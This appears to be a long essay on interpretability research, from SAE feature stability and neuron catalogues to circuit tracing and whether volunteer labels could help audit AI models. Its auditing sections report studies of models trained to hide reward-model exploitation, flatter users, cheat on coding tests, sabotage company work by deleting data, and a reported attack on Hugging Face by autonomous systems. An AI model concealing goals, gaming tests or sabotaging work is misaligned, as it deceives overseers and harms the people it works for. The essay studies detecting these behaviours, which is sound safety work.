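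Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, ran into this problem with a feature that makes a small model name a game. Many of its strongest connections were with features that had no clear link to games. The researchers got a more sensible list by multiplying each weight by

E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later feature, and E is the average over a large body of text. This factor is zero if the features are never active together. It's a job for a computer, and no amount of careful looking at the wiring would replace it. What remains for people is to say what the parts mean, which first requires agreement on what the parts are.

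### Features that depend on the training run

An SAE starts with random numbers, set by a seed, and training gradually adjusts them. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds often end up with different features, which shouldn't happen if SAEs simply uncovered the parts a model is made of. This is partly because several sets of directions can describe the same activations, just as a hiker can give a position in kilometres north and east or in kilometres northeast and northwest.

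To see whether a feature reappears in another SAE, researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity,

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (|d| · |d′|)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on a very small language model, Pythia-70m, changing only the seed. They called a feature stable if both of the other SAEs had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. They did this for three settings of k, the number of features the SAE may use on each token:

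| k | Features active often enough to study | Stable features, as a share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

Most features were hardly ever active at k = 256, but this doesn't explain the collapse, since only about 16% of the active ones were stable. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, Lim and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that two SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features.

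The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict matching rule, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. But the SAEs with less data reproduced the model's activations nearly as well, and automated explanations of their features often scored higher. So an SAE can look finished, and its labels can score well, even though another SAE would divide the model up differently. Volunteers couldn't detect this by checking the labels against excerpts.

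These percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and matching rules. Lim and colleagues' figures are probably somewhat high because their SAEs saw the same data in the same order. Longer training also helped a lot at k = 64 and k = 128.

The instability may be less damaging than it sounds. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others found that the unstable features contribute little to an SAE's accuracy. These features also cluster in regions that reappear in every run, so the SAEs seem to share the regions but divide them differently. Divisions within a single SAE can also be arbitrary. For example, a "sta" feature in the DECODE study apparently left out "state".

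A labelling project could avoid some of the wasted work by choosing features that are likely to be stable. Lim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict stability from six statistics computed from a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a feature's direction lies to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They have tested the classifier only on small models, but using it to choose features for volunteers would take little compute.

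### When the SAE or the model changes

Each feature label is attached to a numbered entry in one SAE. Suppose volunteers have labelled 10,000 features of an SAE, and researchers replace it with one that shares 30% of its features. Software could match the shared features and transfer about 3,000 labels. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, matched features were mostly active on the same tokens (the median correlation was 0.90), so most of the transferred labels should still fit. Someone would have to label the rest of the new SAE from scratch.

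More work is lost when a new model replaces the old one, because a part's number in the old model doesn't identify a matching part in the new one. The millions of features that Templeton and colleagues found in 2024 belong to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced, whereas FlyWire's connectome will always describe the fly brain it was made from.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, seems to disturb less. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned open models with the same neuron in the original, and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. Neuron labels might therefore survive many updates. But these models had been trained to show specific bad behaviours, and a commercial update may change more.

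### Neurons as a fixed list

Neurons don't depend on an SAE's seed. The neuron that promotes "John" in Llama 3.1 8B is number 2,760 in layer 28, and everyone who downloads the model finds it in the same place. A public catalogue of neurons would therefore stay valid as long as people used the model. Recent work has also considerably weakened the old objection that neurons are too polysemantic to label.

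Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers w to the model's running state, multiplied by its activation a:

contribution = a · w

Two texts may look unrelated but activate a neuron for the same reason, as with the password tool and the Gospel. The researchers tested their interpretations of neurons by switching the neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. So a short catalogue entry could work for most neurons, as long as it describes the neuron's output as well as what activates it.

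Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata makes the broader estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

On this account, much of what looks like polysemanticity arises because a neuron picks up related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A volunteer who saw the neuron only after training might well find it incoherent.

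The 90% figure is hard to compare with older ones. In 2023 the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable has also changed. Cammarata says the number depends on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could count those as separate things.

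*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that researchers define a unit with a single meaning in several ways. Under one definition, the unit activates on a coherent set of inputs. Under another, it has a single effect in the model's computation. A unit can meet only one of these definitions, so a crowd project would have to pick one and explain it to volunteers. Otherwise they would disagree about the instructions, which voting can't resolve.

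In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each time the model ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions. A judge model that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage, though the test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random. A more impressive result is that the descriptions could be used to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

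*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. The team used this to trace circuits through neurons without an SAE.

The main doubt is that a full account of how a model processes one token could be far too long for anyone to read, even if each neuron were easy to describe. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had also left one always-active part of their model untouched. When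 inneratom-ai counted that part, the model needed about 12% of its active neurons.

Older vision models also give some contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that combinations of neurons explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, better than single neurons did. We can probably infer little about current language models from this result. Cammarata reports that in the last layer of InceptionV1, another old vision model, ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpretable neurons from almost none to 99–100%.

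There is decent evidence that a neuron catalogue would last and that short descriptions would cover much of what neurons do. The 90% estimate still needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai plans to test it with a labelling study.

Machines have already begun to fill in the catalogue. Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work, has published the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online atlas of all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B. Goodfire pushed each neuron's activation up and then down, asked the model "Who are you?" and had Claude Haiku 5.5 categorise the replies. When neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up, the model answered that it was a smallpox virus. According to the site, no human has checked the labels. Volunteers could easily check a sample, because each entry is only a short reply and a category.

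The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are now less interested in a complete map. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but that over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A crowd could still finish a map that these teams had given up on, but fewer people would want to use it.

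### Tracing one answer

Labels for single parts don't explain how a model reaches an answer. Attribution graphs try to do that, one answer at a time. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on an 18-layer model that had to finish an acronym. The prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continued with "DAG". They traced this answer in six steps:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's layers of neurons using features, much as an SAE does. With this stand-in, the model's top choice for the next token matched the original on only 50% of test prompts, so they added a correction that made the two match exactly on this prompt.
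2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer.
3. They pruned the graph. This typically removes about 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
4. They labelled the remaining features by reading excerpts and looking at which output words each feature promoted.
5. They put features with the same role into groups, called supernodes.
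6. They suppressed one group at a time in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

The second step is simple arithmetic. The total input to a feature t is

hₜ = Σ aₛ · wₛₜ

summed over all the earlier parts s that feed into it, where aₛ is the activation of part s and wₛₜ is the weight between the two on this prompt. An earlier feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.

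The finished graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", the features for writing "DA" weakened, as expected from the graph. "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the method doesn't explain.

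This work takes skilled people a lot of time. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took "a few hours of human effort". If each attempt takes three hours and only a quarter succeed, as they did for Lindsey and colleagues, each useful graph takes 12 hours. A project with 2,100 volunteer hours a week, as Planet Hunters had, would then produce about 175 useful graphs a week, assuming the volunteers were as good at this as Anthropic's researchers. Current models also reason over thousands of words before they answer, and Anthropic said its method would have to improve to handle that.

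### Which steps could volunteers share?

Which aspect of a feature matters depends on the graph, so volunteers who see only the feature's own page of excerpts may label it unhelpfully. The acronym graph has three features for "digital" that respond to different spellings and contexts, but all that matters about them there is that the word starts with D. In another graph, about Michael Jordan's sport, the researchers included a feature that activates more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A volunteer who saw only its excerpts would reasonably label it "synergy", and anyone reading the graph would then probably discard it.

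Even so, Ameisen and colleagues found a lot of structure in their graphs using imperfect labels. They also found that human labels were generally more reliable than their automated ones, at least in 2025. Volunteers could draft labels, and someone with access to the whole graph could then correct them.

Grouping is harder to split into separate tasks, because two features belong together if they play the same role in the particular answer being studied. EyeWire's cubes had the same problem with bipolar cells. A project could perhaps show volunteers two features and their neighbours in the graph and ask whether they play the same role, like the "same or different" question planned for Beta Catchers. Someone would still have to assemble the answers into sensible groups. Naming the finished groups is easy to divide among volunteers.

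Proposing an experiment also requires the whole graph, because a good proposal predicts what should change and what should stay the same, and both depend on the paths between groups. Running the experiment requires no volunteers. So the most promising approach is probably to train a small number of people and give each of them an entire graph, as FlyWire did with cells.

The tools for this are already public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that calculates graphs for popular open models and lets people annotate them in a browser and change features to see how the model's output responds. Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs. The best-documented use so far is by professional researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, whose joint replications and extensions Neuronpedia published.

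Researchers have also worked on automating the grouping step. Ameisen and colleagues tried several methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a simpler approach, in which a language model forms the groups from the feature descriptions. On automated measures, the model's groups were as interpretable as those made by people. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, like the one about Dallas.

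That is an easy case because everyone knows which intermediate step to expect, so an unfamiliar circuit would be a much better test. Still, a language model can now do at least the routine part of grouping, the tedious manual work that a crowd might have taken over.

### Testing a circuit by changing it

Circuit claims have one big advantage over feature labels because they predict what happens when someone interferes with the model. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the last digit from 6 and 9, and others estimate the size of the sum. If this is right, suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 should make the last digit wrong but leave the size mostly unchanged.

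When they did this, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit matched 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the idea of separate paths, but not every detail of the explanation. A vote among volunteers could not have shown so clearly which parts were supported.

A crowd project could use such experiments as a partial substitute for ground truth. Players would propose a circuit and predict the effect of a change, and running the model would test the prediction within moments. This would be closer to Foldit than to EyeWire, since one good proposal could succeed even if most were bad.

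But the score would need careful design. Lindsey and colleagues note that their method holds some parts of the model fixed during an experiment, so some effects are bound to match the graph. They put the most weight on changes in the model's output. They also choose their labels and groups before they measure anything, so they can't adjust their explanation to fit the result. Players should have to do the same. Experimenters also choose how strongly to suppress a group and over which layers, and a game would have to fix these choices in advance. For the acronym, the researchers picked the range of layers that produced the largest effect.

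Another common experiment, activation patching, has similar weaknesses. The researcher runs a prompt about Dallas and then an altered version about Oakland, and copies the activation of one part k from the first run into the second. If F measures how strongly the model favours "Austin", the effect of that part is

Δ(k) = F(Oakland run with part k from the Dallas run) − F(Oakland run)

A large Δ suggests that the part matters. But in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of F can change which parts look most important, and that some alterations push the model into states it never normally enters. Even if every part has a large effect, researchers should also remove the parts of the proposed circuit one at a time and check that each removal makes the circuit's behaviour match the full model's less closely.

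More than one circuit may pass these checks. Lan and colleagues cite research suggesting that several different circuits can match the same behaviour equally well. An experiment can therefore rule out a bad explanation without identifying a single correct one. In a brain image, by contrast, each branch belongs to a particular cell, even if no one can tell which.

### Reviewing circuit claims together

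Experts disagree about circuits too. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory but seemingly credible explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. In 2025 a third paper put them into a common framework and showed that each was partly right, but that their methods had been too different to compare directly.

Lan and colleagues propose that the field review such claims continuously instead of stopping at publication. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results on a shared platform, where others could build on them. Much of this material is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Practices that proved useful would become written guidelines, and the platform would record which evidence and assumptions each claim depends on.

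Some of the suggested guidelines are simple checks, such as testing on randomly selected examples instead of favourable ones, or running the method on a random model to see whether it still "finds" something. The proposal remains untested, and according to the paper, nobody should trust such a system until people have tried it and refined it.

Its contributors would mostly be researchers, but this may be the most realistic form of crowd work on circuits. An amateur who has learned the browser tool could take a published claim, repeat the experiment on fifty new prompts and report where the claim fails. That would be useful even if the amateur could never have discovered the circuit. But it would not have settled the disagreement between the two studies, which took somebody who understood both methods well enough to see why they couldn't be compared.

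## Would crowd labels help an auditor of a large model?

Auditing means examining a model for hidden or harmful dispositions. Volunteers could help an auditor by checking a random sample of feature labels, which would show how far to trust the rest. They would be much less likely to find a dangerous feature, since there may be only a handful among millions. In published tests, feature labels have mostly been a modest help. Only small teams of specialists have inside access to the leading companies' models.

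### What an auditor has to find out

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model secretly slants its policy advice in favour of one country. The auditor has to find the few features connected with this. Labels help because they make millions of numbered features searchable, but a search for the country's name will miss a relevant feature labelled "official statements".

A label alone can't show that these features affect the model's answers, so the auditor then has to test this with an experiment, such as suppressing the features.

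The hardest part of an audit is knowing how much it has missed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, frames this as "Did our audit catch everything?" and describes studying it with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a particular problem and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Because the problem was planted, the audit can be checked against ground truth, which feature labelling lacks.

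### The 2025 auditing exercise

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic describe the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. The training data included invented documents describing odd features that raise these scores, such as chocolate in recipes, and the model learned to give its answers those features. The researchers then trained it to hide this objective.

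Four teams of researchers investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The successful teams' methods included SAE features, revealing prompts and searches of the training data. Features can help an auditor trace a strange answer to its cause. The auditor sees which features were active during the answer, reads their labels and excerpts, and looks for training documents that activate the same features.

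Other methods needed no labels. A search of the training data could find the invented documents directly. The same study also introduced a method in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal information the model has learned to hide when it answers as the assistant.

Since the winning teams could combine several methods, their success doesn't show how much the labels contributed. The result suggests that access matters, although one failed team is weak evidence. An open crowd working on a commercial model would have the same limited access as that team.

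### Repeating the exercise with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic also considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics. So its researchers gave the same model to an AI agent with tools for chatting, searching the training data and looking at features. In one run, the agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess by testing the model.

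A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic says interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to success. This is decent evidence that features can help an audit, but it comes from one model, which the researchers had also used while developing the agent. Pooling many separate attempts is one of the main things a crowd could offer, and here AI agents did that instead.

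*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test, with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constantly flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and had been further trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

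The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The most effective tools used another model to write many varied prompts for the target. One of these tools, which had the target continue pieces of plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

SAE features provided little benefit overall. The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target model and listed the most active features on each token, after filtering out tokens where the features had no common theme. It helped in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool added. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. But two prompting tools that needed no access to the model's internals each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

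Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The SAE tool showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agent often failed to use it and asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. More accurate labels would not have fixed this. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to come up with the right hypothesis, even though checking one is easy.

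A misleading tool can also make an audit worse. One tool meant to make the target model more honest often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Wrong feature labels could waste an auditor's time in the same way.

The study didn't vary the quality of the labels, so better ones might still help in some cases. A stronger agent might also follow up clues better than Haiku did. But these models may have been easier to audit than real ones, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, interpretability tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

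### A person who read the transcripts

An experiment at Anthropic in January 2026 showed that a person could still add something to an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor then put the models through thousands of test conversations and scored them for signs of trouble.

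A researcher had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's summary and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but they got lost in the averages. Suppose ten conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage instead of 2. The average rises by only

10 × (10 − 2) / 2,000 = 0.04

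The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

This is good evidence for having a person in the audit, but weak evidence for a crowd. The researcher played a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, and read conversations rather than feature labels. The saboteurs also had no training in hiding their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless versions had behaved as well as Anthropic's released model. Still, if a company were willing to share flagged conversations, reading them seems a better use of extra people than labelling features.

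### Checking a sample or searching for one feature

A random sample shows roughly what share of the labels is wrong, however large the full set is. The margin of error is widest when half of the labels are wrong. For a sample of 400 it is then

1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 400 ) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

Mistakes by the volunteers can matter more than the size of the sample. If a share p of the labels is wrong and each verdict is wrong with probability e, volunteers will on average reject a share of

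p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 10% of labels are wrong and volunteers err 23% of the time, as the crowdworkers who judged images did, the volunteers will reject about 28% of the labels. An auditor who knows their error rate can correct for this, but the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 8. Having several careful people judge each label would help.

A random sample is almost useless for finding one particular feature. If volunteers read a random 1% of the features, there is only a 1% chance that the dangerous one is among them. Even if any of ten features would expose the problem, the chance of seeing at least one is

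1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Finding no dangerous features in a sample isn't very reassuring either. If a random sample of n features contains none, the share in the full set could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The largest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had around 12 million live features. Volunteers could spend 2,000 hours reading a random 120,000 of them at a minute each, find no dangerous ones, and still have missed about 300.

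An auditor would do better to start from a suspicious answer and look at which features were active. In that SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so one person could read all the features for a token in a few hours. The auditor could also search the labels for relevant words, or look for features that became more active after a stage of training. Volunteers might improve the labels on such a shortlist, but the auditor can read it without them.

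To estimate what a search misses, auditors can plant problems and count how many it finds. One of Anthropic's agents from 2025 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Two groups can also audit a model separately and compare their lists. If one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the total is probably about

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the groups have found 25, so about five are missing. The true number will be higher if both groups tend to overlook the same kinds of problem.

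### Obstacles to an open crowd

Volunteers can't inspect the features of a closed model unless its developer gives them access. Companies have reasons to refuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Volunteers can instead study open-weight models, which anyone can download. The AuditBench models are public, and similar models with unpublished answers would give volunteers good practice. Their methods might carry over to closed models, but most of their labels wouldn't.

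Labeling many safety features also requires specialist knowledge, for instance to tell a routine laboratory procedure from a dangerous one. A project could recruit biologists and security engineers, test them and give them the relevant features, much as FlyWire selected its volunteers. That would probably work, but it would replace the open crowd with a small vetted group. The group might also have to keep some results private, because a list of an open model's most dangerous features could help someone strengthen them.

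Some of the features that matter most will activate on violent or abusive text. Neuronpedia hid such text from everyone. A project could instead let adults choose which subjects they will read about, and leave the worst material to software or trained staff. This would protect volunteers, but they would contribute least on some of the subjects an auditor cares about.

Contributors may also mislabel features on purpose. A single false label could be enough to hide a dangerous feature from a search. Giving each feature to several people helps, as long as they can't choose which features they get. If 5% of contributors are working together and each feature goes to three people at random, the saboteurs will have a majority on a share of

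3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of features, and they can't control which ones. If they could choose, three accounts would be enough to take over any feature they liked.

Hidden test items with known answers catch careless labelers more easily than saboteurs, who can label honestly except on the few features they care about. The test items should therefore include known dangerous features. Automated scoring would catch plainly false labels, since "knitting" won't predict when a feature for explosives is active. It might miss a label that is true but vague, such as "chemistry".

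Labels also go out of date quickly. Treutlein and colleagues mention audits of four Claude models that Anthropic released in 2025. Planet Hunters averaged 2,100 volunteer hours a week, and at that rate, labelling 12 million features at a minute each would take nearly two years. Volunteers' labels could stay useful for longer on open models, which remain available, and on neurons, whose labels may survive fine-tuning. Volunteers could also repeat a 400-label check for each new model, since collecting one opinion on every label takes only a few hours of work.

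### Who has inside access

Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the evaluators' conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

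This is a big change from testing a model from outside. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

Evaluators with inside access can't show the public everything they see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement.

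In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company. Two of them published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two.

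| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
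| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI |

These arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that few of them seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

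Transluce says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Unpaid volunteers would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Volunteers could study a public model without anyone's approval and publish all their evidence.

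But the embedded teams can examine things an open crowd can't, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. They also have the experience to decide what is worth investigating. Of OpenAI's four assessors, only Goodfire was assigned work centred on interpretability. The others mainly study training, tests and behaviour, so a large set of feature labels probably wouldn't help them much.

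### Public testing of behaviour

A crowd is better suited to testing what a model does than to labelling its features. A contributor looks for a prompt that makes the model do something it shouldn't, and submits the prompt with the model's answer. The organisers can rerun the prompt several times to see whether the result repeats. Someone still has to judge whether the answer is harmful, but that is usually easier than deciding whether a label covers everything a feature responds to.

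As in Foldit, one success can make up for thousands of failed attempts, and contributors see their results immediately. They don't need the model's weights, and a false report does limited damage because the prompt won't work when someone else tries it.

Public testing can still miss problems that appear mainly inside a company. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs misbehaved on Anthropic's internal work and, to a lesser degree, on similar coding tasks, but generally not elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public can test it. Its main example is an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which happened too early in development for tests of a finished model to catch.
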